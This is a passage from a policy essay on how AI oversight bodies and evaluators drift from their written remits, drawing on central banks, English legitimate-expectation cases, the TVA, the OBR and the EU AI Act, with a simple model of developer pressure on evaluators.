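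European regulators also had outside support from European Union law. Politicians who have given powers to an agency often try to take some back, and Rangoni (2022) found in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* that EU law was a significant factor in limiting such attempts, through enforcement and the threat of legal action. The United States and Britain, by contrast, have no treaty obligation to keep an AI testing institute.

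### Central bank governors who leave early

Economists met the gap between law and practice earlier, because they wanted to know whether independent central banks kept inflation down. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored central bank laws in up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. They coded 16 provisions from 0 to 1, covering the governor's appointment and dismissal, disputes with the government over policy, the bank's objectives, and limits on lending to the state. For the governor's term, for example, a bank scored 1 if the term was longer than eight years and 0 if it was shorter than four or at the discretion of whoever made the appointment. (CAISSI's director, who has no fixed term, would score 0.)

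They expected the law to be an incomplete guide because a statute cannot specify who prevails in every situation, and the gaps "are filled by tradition at best and by power politics at worst". Officials may also ignore a clear provision. So they recorded how often governors actually changed and sent a questionnaire to monetary policy specialists in 23 countries.

Greater legal independence for central banks was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing countries, where rapid turnover of governors was associated with higher inflation. Cukierman and colleagues concluded that practice departed further from the law in developing countries, and that a governor's actual time in office was a better guide to independence there. High inflation may also lead a government to dismiss a governor, so the direction of causation is somewhat uncertain.

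No monthly statistic like the inflation rate will show whether an AI testing institute has lost its independence. A year without a serious incident could mean that the models were safe, that the testers did their work or that everyone was lucky. Outsiders have to rely on cruder signs, such as how long directors stay and whether reports keep appearing. The central bank evidence suggests that in countries where officials do not reliably follow the law, those signs are a better guide to independence than the founding text.

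### How optional guidance becomes hard to refuse

Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, studied how official advice comes to bind companies that are legally free to ignore it. American agencies can make binding rules, usually after publishing a draft and considering public comments. They can also issue guidance, which explains how they read the law or plan to use their discretion. Guidance doesn't require this procedure because it is not supposed to bind anyone, but companies have long complained that it does.

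For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), Parrillo interviewed 135 people from agencies, industry and nongovernmental organisations. He found that many companies felt they had to follow guidance, and that the pressure depended mostly on how the law structured their dealings with the agency. A drug company that needs approval to sell a product will not spend months arguing that a guideline is optional, because each month of delay costs it sales. A bank deals with the same supervisors year after year and wants their good opinion. Companies can more easily risk departing from guidance when an agency acts only after a violation, unless the penalties are ruinous. Many companies also employ compliance staff whose training and professional standing incline them to follow official advice.

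| Pressure on a company | Closest counterpart for AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|
| It needs approval before it can act | None in American or British law, although OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back from the public after talks with the White House |
| It deals with the same officials repeatedly | Strong, because a few developers return to the same governments and evaluators with each new model |
| It fears enforcement afterwards | Weak from the testing institutes, which cannot punish anyone, but stronger from departments that can impose export controls |
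| Its own staff favour compliance | Safety teams, whose influence inside the companies varies |

Parrillo found that officials are under pressure too. When an agency lets one company depart from its guidance, competitors that paid to comply accuse it of favouritism, and advocacy groups or members of Congress may do the same. Each exception also takes staff time to study the company's circumstances and work out a justification, and it encourages other companies to ask for the same. Officials who insist on guidance are therefore often trying to be consistent, and may have no wish to coerce anyone. Companies also want consistency, at least when a competitor is asking for the exception.

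A similar process turned the invented school-software panel's advice into a veto, and it does not require anyone to want a binding rule. Interviews cannot show how often guidance binds across the whole government, and people in industry had reason to emphasise the pressure on them. But agency officials described many of the same pressures from their own side, which makes the account more credible than a survey of complaints.

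Parrillo recommended that agencies stay open to exceptions and give reasons for each one, so that others in the same position could ask for the same treatment. That takes money and people. An institute with a small staff would find it cheaper to apply one test to everybody, and that test could become a requirement it never meant to impose.

Much of the pressure in his study came from the legal powers behind the guidance. Neither AI testing institute has such powers, so their advice should bind less unless someone else, such as a government purchasing agency, an insurer or a large customer, attaches a consequence to it. Demand for consistency is also weak among private evaluators so far. OpenAI agreed different terms with each of its four outside assessors, and no rival developer is in a position to object.

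### When English courts enforce a practice

Parrillo's companies complied because refusing was expensive. Courts occasionally hold a public body to its own past conduct, and in England they do so mainly through the doctrine of legitimate expectation. The doctrine's best-known case concerned Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British signals intelligence agency.

Staff at GCHQ had been free to join trade unions since 1947, and managers had regularly consulted the unions before making important changes to conditions of service. In December 1983 Margaret Thatcher, as Minister for the Civil Service, ordered without consultation that staff could no longer belong to national unions. The unions went to court, and the House of Lords decided the case, *Council of Civil Service Unions v Minister for the Civil Service*, in November 1984.

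No statute required the government to consult the unions, but Lord Fraser held that a legitimate expectation could arise from an express promise or from a "regular practice which the claimant can reasonably expect to continue". The unions would have been entitled to consultation on that basis. They lost because the government gave evidence that consulting them might have provoked the kind of industrial action that had disrupted GCHQ before, and the judges accepted that national security came first. The ban on trade unions at GCHQ lasted until 1997.

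The duty in that case was only to consult, after which the minister could have imposed the ban anyway. In *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal went further and held an authority to the substance of its promise. Pamela Coughlan had been severely disabled in a road accident. She agreed to move from a hospital to Mardon House, a purpose-built home, after the health authority assured her and a few other patients that they could live there for as long as they chose. Five years later the authority decided to close the home to save money.

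The court distinguished three situations. Sometimes a public body only has to consider its earlier policy before changing it. Sometimes it must consult the people affected. Sometimes a promise is so specific, and breaking it would be so unfair, that the court will ask whether any public interest is strong enough to justify the breach. Coughlan won on the third ground. Her case was stronger because the promise was explicit, it covered only a handful of people, and the consequences of keeping it would be mainly financial.

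Practice alone rarely creates a duty that a claimant can enforce against a public body. In *Davies v HMRC* (2011), a dispute over tax residence, the UK Supreme Court looked for a practice "so unambiguous, so widespread, so well-established and so well-recognised" that it amounted to a commitment to a group of taxpayers. The claimants failed to show one. Even a long-standing habit does not meet that standard if officials follow it for their own convenience.

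The most plausible claim against the AI Security Institute would come from an identifiable group, perhaps testing firms or academic laboratories, that the institute had regularly consulted and then stopped consulting before a decision that harmed them. The institute's lack of a founding statute would not matter, because the judges in the GCHQ case reviewed a decision made under the royal prerogative. A member of the public who wanted the institute to keep publishing test results would have a much weaker claim. The institute has made no specific promise to that person, and the founding paper's statements about what it will not do would count against anyone who claimed it had taken on a regulator's role.

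Even a good legal claim could fail the way the unions' did. Ministers often justify the institute's work on security grounds. If they stopped it from publishing a result or consulting a critic, they would probably say national security required it, and English judges seldom second-guess that justification when the government produces some evidence for it.

The doctrine applies to bodies exercising public functions, not to developers, so no British court would use it to make Anthropic hand over a model merely because the company had handed over earlier ones. American courts have no general equivalent, even for government. They may require an agency that changes a policy to consider the people who relied on the old one, but that requirement is much weaker than holding the agency to an unwritten practice, and it would have given the public little help when CAISSI stopped publishing.

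### Agencies that are independent by convention

The United States has a tradition of unwritten restraint, though its courts do not enforce it. In *Conventions of Agency Independence* (2013), the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule argued that lawyers were wrong to judge an agency's independence, as they usually do, by whether its statute lets the president dismiss its heads only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. He pointed out that several agencies generally regarded as independent, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had no such provision. Other agencies had one and still did what the White House, Congress or an interest group wanted.

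He argued that the SEC was protected by a convention in the British sense, the kind of rule that Jennings's questions are meant to identify. Presidents avoided dismissing SEC members over policy because they and everyone around them thought it would be wrong, or at least expected an outcry. The convention also influenced the Supreme Court. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), a case about a board that the SEC supervises, the parties agreed that SEC members had protection from dismissal, and the Court decided the case on that assumption although no statute gave them that protection.

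Since 2025 President Trump has repeatedly departed from these conventions. Early that year he removed Ellen Weintraub from the Federal Election Commission, whose statute also has no protection from dismissal. She called the removal illegal but did not get her post back. In February 2025 he issued an executive order requiring independent agencies to submit significant regulations to the White House for review. Presidents since Ronald Reagan had exempted them from this review. The order did not apply to the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

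The Supreme Court has meanwhile weakened officials' written protections against dismissal. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (May 2025), it let the president keep members of two labour boards out of office while they challenged their dismissal, even though statutes limited his power to remove them. It distinguished the Federal Reserve from these boards as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". In September it issued a similar order on Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, and in December it heard argument on whether Congress could limit the president's power to dismiss such officials at all.

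These cases concern statutes, so they do not directly contradict Vermeule. A president who may lawfully dismiss a commissioner can still follow a convention of not doing so. If statutory protection ends, more agencies will depend on convention alone. But the Court's reasoning also undermines the belief that sustained the convention. Someone who thinks the Constitution gives presidents full control of the executive branch will see their restraint as optional, or even as a failure to do their job.

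The Federal Communications Commission shows how quickly a public body can drop a long-standing claim to independence. Its statute never protected its members from dismissal, yet for decades almost everyone called it independent, and its website described it that way. At a Senate hearing in December 2025, its chairman, Brendan Carr, said that it was not formally an independent agency, citing the lack of legal protection. The word "independent" disappeared from the website's description of the commission the same day. Carr was right about the statute, but it had also lacked that protection throughout the decades when the commission was considered independent.

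CAISSI has less to lose than the SEC and the FCC because it never had their decades of presidential restraint. The American experience suggests that a reputation for independence would not have protected it from a president willing to ignore criticism. A statute limiting his power to dismiss the director might not protect it either, since it would face the same constitutional objection as the labour boards' protections. That objection does not apply to British institutions or to private boards, whose members can rely on any terms in their contract or charter.

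### The Tennessee Valley Authority and its local partners

Unwritten commitments can also grow from a body's efforts to win support. The classic account is *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), by the sociologist Philip Selznick, who did fieldwork at the Tennessee Valley Authority in the early 1940s. Congress had created this federal corporation in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region covering parts of seven states.

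The TVA's leaders said they worked through the "grass roots". They argued that a federal body should share its work with the people and institutions of the valley rather than impose plans from Washington. The founding act authorised cooperation with farmers and agricultural research stations, but it did not specify how much control over policy the TVA should hand over, or which local people it should work with. The doctrine was useful partly because it was vague. It gave the leaders an answer to critics who saw the new corporation as a federal invasion, and few people could object to local participation.

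In agriculture, the local institutions organised enough to take part were the state agricultural colleges and their extension services, which sent advisers to farmers in each county. These services had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, the main lobby for better-off farmers. The TVA delegated much of its farm programme to the colleges, including distributing fertiliser for trials, and staffed its own agricultural department largely with people from the same background. One of its three original directors, Harcourt Morgan, had been president of the University of Tennessee.

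The colleges became powerful defenders of the TVA, but over time the TVA adopted their alliances, rivalries and opinions. Its agricultural staff opposed the work of the Farm Security Administration, a federal agency that helped tenants and poor farmers, and kept the federal Soil Conservation Service at a distance. Black agricultural colleges had almost no part in the programme. The TVA had planned to keep broad strips of land around its reservoirs in public ownership, partly for conservation, but under pressure from the agricultural side it began buying as little as it could.

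Selznick called this process co-optation, in which an organisation brings outsiders into its leadership or policymaking to ward off a threat to its stability. In formal co-optation, the organisation gives people a visible role and some of the administrative work but keeps the power, as the TVA did with many of its local citizens' associations. In informal co-optation, it gives real influence, usually without announcing it, to a group strong enough to hurt it, such as the colleges.

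No written rule required the TVA to defend the colleges against other federal agencies. It did so because losing their support would have harmed it, which fits the definition of an informal mandate used here. Selznick thought the TVA's leaders did not foresee most of these commitments when they adopted the doctrine. Harcourt Morgan's career gives some reason to doubt this, since he knew the colleges well and may have wanted much of what happened. Selznick studied only one organisation, so his book is better evidence of how such commitments form than of how often they do.

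His two forms of co-optation fit the AI cases fairly well. Axon gave its ethics board a visible role but kept control of the decisions, so the arrangement was mostly formal co-optation, although the members had some leverage when they resigned. The relationship between evaluators and developers is closer to the informal kind, judging by what the METR investigators admitted about how they drafted the Hugging Face report. The AI Security Institute calls its dealings with developers "trusted relationships", a phrase about as vague as "grass roots" and just as hard to oppose.

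AI oversight bodies are unlikely to repeat the TVA's experience exactly. The TVA had dams, land and its own income from electricity, so it could have survived a quarrel with the colleges more easily than an evaluator could survive losing access to every developer. But the colleges were permanent neighbours with a shared view of farming, whereas AI developers compete with each other and disagree in public about regulation, so an evaluator that upsets one may still be welcome at another.

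Selznick identified the Tennessee Valley Authority's commitments by looking at who lost from them, mainly tenants, Black farmers and rival agencies, none of whom had a say in the arrangement. It would be worth studying an AI oversight body the same way. If its work on a subject kept shrinking, although no written rule or minister required it to stop, and the people who needed that work had no way to punish it, the most likely explanation would be an understanding with someone who could punish it.

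## Designs that keep remit and practice together

The Tennessee Valley Authority defended the agricultural colleges because losing their support would have harmed it more than keeping it. Any body that receives an unwritten request weighs complying against refusing in a similar way, and its designers can make either choice more or less harmful to it. A small model, meant only as an illustration, gives a rough idea of how much each change achieves. It is in the spirit of *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2002), which analyses informal agreements that last without court enforcement because both sides value the relationship.

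### A model of quiet pressure

Suppose a developer gives an evaluator access to its models, and this access is worth V to the evaluator in each period, such as each model release. In every period the developer also makes an unwritten request, such as leaving an awkward subject out of the report. Complying makes the evaluator's work less useful, which lowers its payoff by c. If the evaluator refuses, it keeps its access for the current period, but with probability p the developer ends the access permanently from the next period. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the evaluator gives to the next period compared with this one.

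An evaluator that always complies earns V − c in every period, which is worth (V − c) / (1 − δ) in total today. An evaluator that always refuses earns V now and still has access in the next period with probability 1 − p. If W is the total value of refusing, then

W = V + δ(1 − p)W, which gives W = V / (1 − δ + δp).

The evaluator complies if (V − c) / (1 − δ) is at least as large as W. Rearranging this condition gives

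c ≤ Vδp / (1 − δ + δp).

The right-hand side is the highest cost the evaluator will accept to meet a request. With V = 10 and δ = 0.9, it is about 8.2 when p = 0.5, 4.7 when p = 0.1, and 1.5 when p = 0.02.

A developer that retaliates after only one refusal in ten can still obtain favours that cancel out nearly half the value of the evaluator's access, because an evaluator that keeps refusing runs the same risk every period. Retaliation has to become very rare before the evaluator can refuse most requests. An absence of retaliation is also weak evidence that there is no threat, because developers have nothing to punish when the threat makes evaluators comply.

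A more patient evaluator is more compliant. If δ falls to 0.5 while p stays at 0.1, the threshold drops to about 0.9, because the evaluator cares little about losing future access. An assessor on a short pilot could be blunt at little risk if it did not hope for a longer contract.

The model leaves out conviction, law and reputation. An evaluator may agree to keep a security flaw quiet until the developer repairs it because the evaluator thinks this is right, whatever the value of p. A statute may forbid the evaluator to comply with the developer's request. An evaluator known for giving in becomes less useful even to the developer, because the developer's customers stop believing the evaluator's reports. A developer known for punishing critics may find that only weak evaluators will work with it. Real developers also have milder options than ending access, such as answering questions slowly.

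### A legal right to see the model

A statutory right of access lowers p, because a developer cannot lawfully cut off an examiner who refuses. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such right, so it depended on goodwill during the 2026 access dispute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation would change this.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces them. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office has had the power since 2 August 2026 to request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. Providers have to answer the office's requests even if they disliked its earlier findings.

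These powers are in force, but there is little experience of their use. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which wants early enforcement, predicting that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years". A Commission official told Soares that the office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. That is a sensible way to begin. But if the office only ever makes informal requests, it could become bound by an informal mandate not to use its powers, because developers may come to see a formal demand as hostile and officials may hesitate to make one.

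A right of access also does not stop a government from retaliating. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

The outside scientists who advise the AI Office do not share its powers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the panel advises on the enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, and that its members may not take instructions from anyone. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), if the member leading a task wants documents from a company, at least a third of the panel must support the request. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and gives reasons if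 it refuses. The panel therefore depends on the AI Office for information, much as an evaluator depends on a developer.

The panel can also act without an invitation. By a simple majority, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model it suspects of posing a concrete risk across the EU. The office has two weeks to process the alert, although it can first ask for more information, and the alert is not considered complete until the panel provides it. The office must then either open formal measures or close the alert. The regulation requires the office to give reasons for refusing a request for documents, but not for closing an alert. No alert is on record so far, but the European Commission reports that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people had lost control of AI models.

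Some American state legislators have turned to private auditors instead, through SB 315 in Illinois and two 2025 bills in California. As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, California's SB 813 would have the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer could use the certificate in its defence if sued over injury or property damage. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before doing audits that state law requires, and would let people report an auditor's misconduct.

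Laws of this kind can guarantee that some auditor sees the model, but they do not protect any particular auditor. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, it can hire another next year, and p is as high as before for the auditor it drops. Registration helps a little, because an auditor that gives in to a client then risks its standing with the state. None of the three measures has a public record of completed audits, so their effect on auditors' candour is untested.

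### Money and a second source

An evaluator that loses one developer may still have other work. If that work is worth U per period, the threshold in the model becomes (V − U)δp / (1 − δ + δp). With U = 6 and p = 0.1, the threshold falls from 4.7 to about 1.9. Working with several developers, having a guaranteed budget or drawing an academic salary can raise U.

Protection of this kind need not be in a statute. The UK government set up the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010 to produce independent forecasts of the economy and the public finances, which the Treasury had previously made itself. Under the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, the Treasury pays the OBR whatever it "considers appropriate", on any conditions it likes. However, the OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) records that, after a spending review in June 2025, the government confirmed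 the OBR's budget for two further years at the same cash amount. The Treasury could withdraw this commitment without breaking the Act, and inflation will reduce what the money buys. But the commitment lets the OBR plan its staffing, and a sudden cut would now visibly break a promise.

The EU's scientific panel has a less helpful arrangement. The Commission pays members who lead or contribute to tasks the AI Office requests. Members may also prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation does not provide a fee for it, so the work most likely to embarrass the office may be unpaid. Most members, however, are academics with salaries from elsewhere, so losing a place on the panel would not ruin them financially.

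The regulation also bars members from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one, where this could affect their independence. Hjalmar Wijk of METR sits on the panel, and METR has an agreement to assess OpenAI. The rule covers an expert's own jobs and contracts but doesn't make clear how the Commission should treat a contract held by the expert's employer. Members must publish declarations of interest, so outsiders can at least see the connection.

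### Registers of contact and publication dates

A public register of informal requests raises c, the evaluator's loss from complying. At p = 0.1, the evaluator in the model would comply with a request when c is 3, because the threshold for refusing is 4.7. If the public could read about the request and complying lost the evaluator another 2 in trust, c would rise to 5 and the evaluator would refuse. The requester might also prefer to drop the request rather than have it made public.

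The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has kept a register of this kind since 2010 and publishes details of its contact with ministers, their political advisers and private offices, and opposition MPs. The log for autumn 2020 includes two emails from the Chancellor's office about the window for publishing the forecast, and an introductory meeting between the Chancellor and Richard Hughes, the OBR's new chair (Office for Budget Responsibility, 2020). These entries are routine, which is reassuring. Ministers have good reason not to ask the OBR to soften a forecast if they know the request would appear in the same log.

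The title of the 2020 log covers ministers, advisers and private offices, so an approach by an ordinary Treasury official might not appear in it. A one-line summary also doesn't show how hard somebody pressed. In December 2025 an MP asked the Chancellor to publish all her correspondence with the OBR's chair over the previous two months. In the reply, which Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility* (2025) reproduces, the Treasury minister James Murray pointed to the log, which now appears in the foreword to each forecast. A government can therefore point to a register instead of releasing the documents behind it.

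The OBR's leaders also wrote in their 2026 report that, "as in previous years", nobody in government had put pressure on them to change their analysis. Readers learn most from a statement like this when a report omits it after years of including it. An AI testing institute could adopt both practices without new legislation, provided its ministers did not object.

Fixed publication dates work similarly, because they make silence noticeable. The OBR must produce at least two forecasts a year, and it requires ten weeks' notice from the Chancellor for each. CAISSI has no such timetable, so it missed no deadline when its publications reportedly halted in June 2026. If it had been required to publish a quarterly list of completed tests, officials would have had to let it publish, openly break the rule or change the rule.

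Exceptions can weaken a duty to publish. The EU panel's secretariat must put the panel's opinions on a public website without undue delay, unless this would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception is broad, and the AI Office, which receives the panel's advice, helps decide how much of it the public can read because it runs the secretariat jointly with the Commission's research centre.

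### Terms of office and written exclusions

Fixed terms, with removal only for a stated cause, protect a director just as a right of access protects an evaluator. Research on European regulators found that such rules help modestly, on average. Under the OBR's strict rules, the Chancellor can dismiss a member only on listed grounds, such as misconduct, bankruptcy or a long absence from meetings, and needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to dismiss any of the three senior members.

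| | Office for Budget Responsibility | EU scientific panel | EU advisory forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | The Chancellor, with a Commons committee's consent for the three senior posts | The Commission, after a public call | The Commission |
| Length of term | Five years for senior members, who may serve twice | Two years, renewable | Two years, renewable once |
| Work it can begin itself | Its own programme of analysis | Alerts about risky models | Its opinions are at the request of the Commission or member states' representatives |
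| What the public receives | Forecasts and other reports | Opinions, with exceptions for secrecy | An annual report |
| Experience so far | Forecasts since 2010 | Members appointed in June 2026 | Members appointed in June 2026 |

The number of terms matters as well as their length. Senior OBR members can serve only two terms, so the Chancellor has no reappointment to withhold during the second. The Commission decides every two years whether to renew members of the EU panel.

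Strict rules on dismissal do not ensure that a post stays filled. On 26 November 2025, a fault in how the OBR had set up its website let outsiders open its Budget forecast before the Chancellor had announced the Budget. Hughes resigned on 1 December, so the removal procedure was not needed. The other two senior members ran the office, which still had no permanent chair in June 2026. The Treasury handles the recruitment, and the Act's rules on appointments set no deadline for filling a vacancy. A government that disliked a well-protected body could leave a post empty by delaying the appointment.

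A written list of what a body does not do lets it refuse a request without giving offence. The OBR's statute and charter prevent it from examining alternatives to government policy or commenting on whether a policy is good. In 2013 Ed Balls, then Labour's shadow chancellor, wanted the OBR to check his party's election plans. The law did not allow this, and the government declined to change it. This frustrated Labour, but the OBR did not have to choose between helping the opposition and seeming to side with ministers. The British AI institute's founding paper has similar exclusions, including one on decisions to release models. They will protect the institute only if its staff cite them when asked for a verdict.

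The advisory forum, the third body in the table, shows that a written remit has no effect until someone sets up the body. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) describes a forum of 174 members from industry, civil society and academia, which the Commission must consult when it prepares requests for technical standards. But ECNL complains in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) that the Commission didn't choose the members until nine months after applications closed. Meanwhile, officials worked on guidelines for banned and high-risk AI systems, and on amendments to the Act itself, without the forum's advice.

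In July the forum still lacked rules of procedure and co-chairs. ECNL, a civil society group with a member on the forum, also objects that only 36 of the 174 seats went to non-profits, although the Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. It asked whether the forum would become "another lobbying avenue". The answer will depend largely on voting rules and working groups that the Act does not specify, and the forum's early habits may decide much of it.

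### Reviews that adopt a practice or end it

Practice will move away from the text under any of these designs, so somebody has to compare the two periodically. The OBR's non-executive members must appoint an outside reviewer at least once every five years. The February 2025 review recommended that the OBR reconsider when to count a policy's effect on the economy's productive capacity, which matters greatly to ministers who want credit for a reform. That November the OBR published its criteria, under which it will explicitly include such an effect if it expects the policy to change potential output by at least 0.1% by the final year of the forecast. Departments can now read the threshold in advance, so they have less to gain from lobbying for special treatment.

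A body can also try to stop an exception from becoming a custom. After the November 2025 forecast, which had attracted heavy press speculation, Hughes wrote to the Treasury Committee with facts about how earlier drafts had changed. His colleagues later called the letter unusual and wrote that they did not intend it "to become standard practice", because the OBR needs privacy while it prepares a forecast. If MPs ask for another such letter after the next leak, the OBR could point to a statement it made before the dispute began.

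Parliament wrote another of the OBR's practices into law after a government departed from it. In September 2022 the Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast. The 2011 Act did not require a forecast with every such announcement, but the OBR had published one with each Budget since 2010, and investors and MPs expected it. Government borrowing costs jumped, Kwarteng lost his job three weeks later, and the Prime Minister, Liz Truss, resigned soon after. The size of the tax cuts and the fragile finances of some pension funds explain much of the panic, so nobody can say how much the missing forecast contributed. Still, a later government treated the omission as a breach. According to the OBR, the Budget Responsibility Act 2024 requires an independent OBR assessment of any fiscally significant measure, except in certain circumstances.

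Legislation can reduce scrutiny too. The OBR used to assess formally twice a year whether the government was meeting its fiscal targets. The Finance Act 2026 cut this to once a year, and the OBR left the assessment out of its March 2026 forecast. If the OBR had left it out because a minister quietly suggested it, that would have been mandate drift. But the change was in a bill, so MPs could read it, object and vote, and the OBR's practice still matches its remit.

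The EU panel must review its rules of procedure at least every two years, with the agreement of its secretariat. It is too early for the first review, and the requirement covers only procedure. A stronger clause would require a body to list everything it regularly does, or avoids doing, without a written basis. For each item, those who control the remit would have to write a rule or announce that the practice will end. Neither the EU's regulation nor the OBR's statute requires this.

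### Choices open to a company

Companies can adopt most of these designs without new legislation. Jonas Schuett and two co-authors set out the options for an AI company that wants an ethics board, covering its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, voting and resources. They do not recommend one model for every company, but several of their points bear on whether a board's practice will match its written remit.

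One design choice is the source of the board's authority. If a company promises in a contract to follow its board's decisions and then refuses, it will typically have to pay compensation, but the board cannot force it to obey. Schuett and his co-authors consider rights in company law stronger. A company can create these by giving the board a special class of shares, as Anthropic did for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, or perhaps by amending its charter. Schuett and his co-authors expect few companies to accept a board this powerful. That seems right, and a company is most likely to agree when it needs something in return, as OpenAI did when it wanted two attorneys general to accept its restructuring.

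Schuett and his co-authors also advise that removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, and that members should never be removed for their decisions. Meta's charter already rules out removal for that reason. The first appointments need as much care. In 2019 Google closed an external advisory council about a week after announcing it, after protests against two members. Schuett and his co-authors suggest that a separate committee choose the first members, who would then choose their successors.

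Procedural details can make a board that looks strong on paper ineffective. If decisions require too large a majority, the board will rarely make any. If only the company can call a meeting, the board cannot respond to an emergency. A company can also supply information late, or bury the important part in a long document. Schuett and his co-authors suggest that board members build relationships with a few trusted employees and check what they hear against other sources. This is good advice for a board with no better option, but it relies on an unwritten practice that managers may resent. A written right to speak to any employee would be safer, and OpenAI's outside assessors have not obtained one.

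An external board could also serve several companies, which Schuett and his co-authors see as a way to build expertise and share costs. In the model, this raises U as well, because the board would continue operating after a dispute with any one company. METR and Apollo Research already have some of this protection, but the boards at Axon, Meta and OpenAI each served a single company.

For a small advisory panel, the easiest improvement is a longer charter. Half a page could specify which products the panel must see, how many days it gets, whether the company has to wait for its opinion, and what happens if it does not give one. The invented school-software panel became a gatekeeper because customers decided these matters after its charter left them open.

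### What written rules can make worse

Written rules for AI go out of date quickly because developers release new models every few months. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to *Robust governance for the AI Act* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2024), Claudio Novelli and colleagues called this threshold "rapidly outdating" because developers were learning to build powerful models with less computation.

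The usual remedy is to put different rules in different documents. The Commission can adjust the AI Act's threshold without a new Act. The OBR's statute sets out its main duty and its protections, a charter covers the government's fiscal targets and the content of the OBR's reports, a framework document covers its management, and a memorandum of understanding covers how it works with three government departments. The charter dates from February 2026 and the memorandum from November 2023, while the framework has not changed since 2019. The Commons must approve a new charter. The memorandum is easier to revise, and its original 2011 version was explicitly not legally binding. This arrangement works only if the protections are in the document that is hardest to change. An institute whose budget and right to publish appeared only in a memorandum would gain little from also having a statute.

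Legislation can also make a bad remit harder to change. If Congress had copied CAISI's current tasks into law, the centre would have a legal duty to oppose burdensome foreign regulation but still none to tell the public what it found. The EU may already have made a similar, smaller mistake. Novelli and colleagues could not see why the AI Act needed both a scientific panel and an advisory forum, and proposed merging them. Both bodies are now in the Act, so merging them would require an amendment. An expiry date would force legislators to reconsider the remit, but it would also regularly allow the body's opponents to abolish it by doing nothing. It would be less risky to require regular reviews and let the body continue unless legislators vote to close it.

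A more serious worry is that formal rules push influence further out of sight. A minister who cannot dismiss a director can appoint a friendly one, as European governments tended to do at their most protected regulators. An official who wants to stay out of the register can raise a matter at a conference. The register then contains only harmless requests, which makes readers more confident than they should be. Requiring recipients to log every approach, whatever the channel, and protecting staff who report omissions would help, but two people who both want to keep a conversation private usually can.

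Written rights may also damage useful cooperation. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994), Baker, Gibbons and Murphy showed that a good enough formal contract can make an informal agreement impossible to sustain, because the parties then have little to lose if the informal agreement collapses. A developer with a legal duty to provide certain documents might provide exactly those and stop volunteering anything else. The size of this risk depends on how much developers volunteer now. A law could set a minimum and leave the rest to negotiation, so that the examiner would still have that minimum if relations broke down.

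Some drift is useful. No statute required evaluators to publish the conditions under which they worked, and their reports are much better because they do. Meta's Oversight Board learned more about the company's software by looking beyond individual posts than it would have by reviewing only those posts. A reviewer who treated every unwritten practice as a fault would have stopped both practices. It would be better to let a new practice run for a fixed period, say a year, while the body states publicly that it is an experiment and records who asked for it. At the end, reviewers would know what the practice had achieved and who would object if it stopped.
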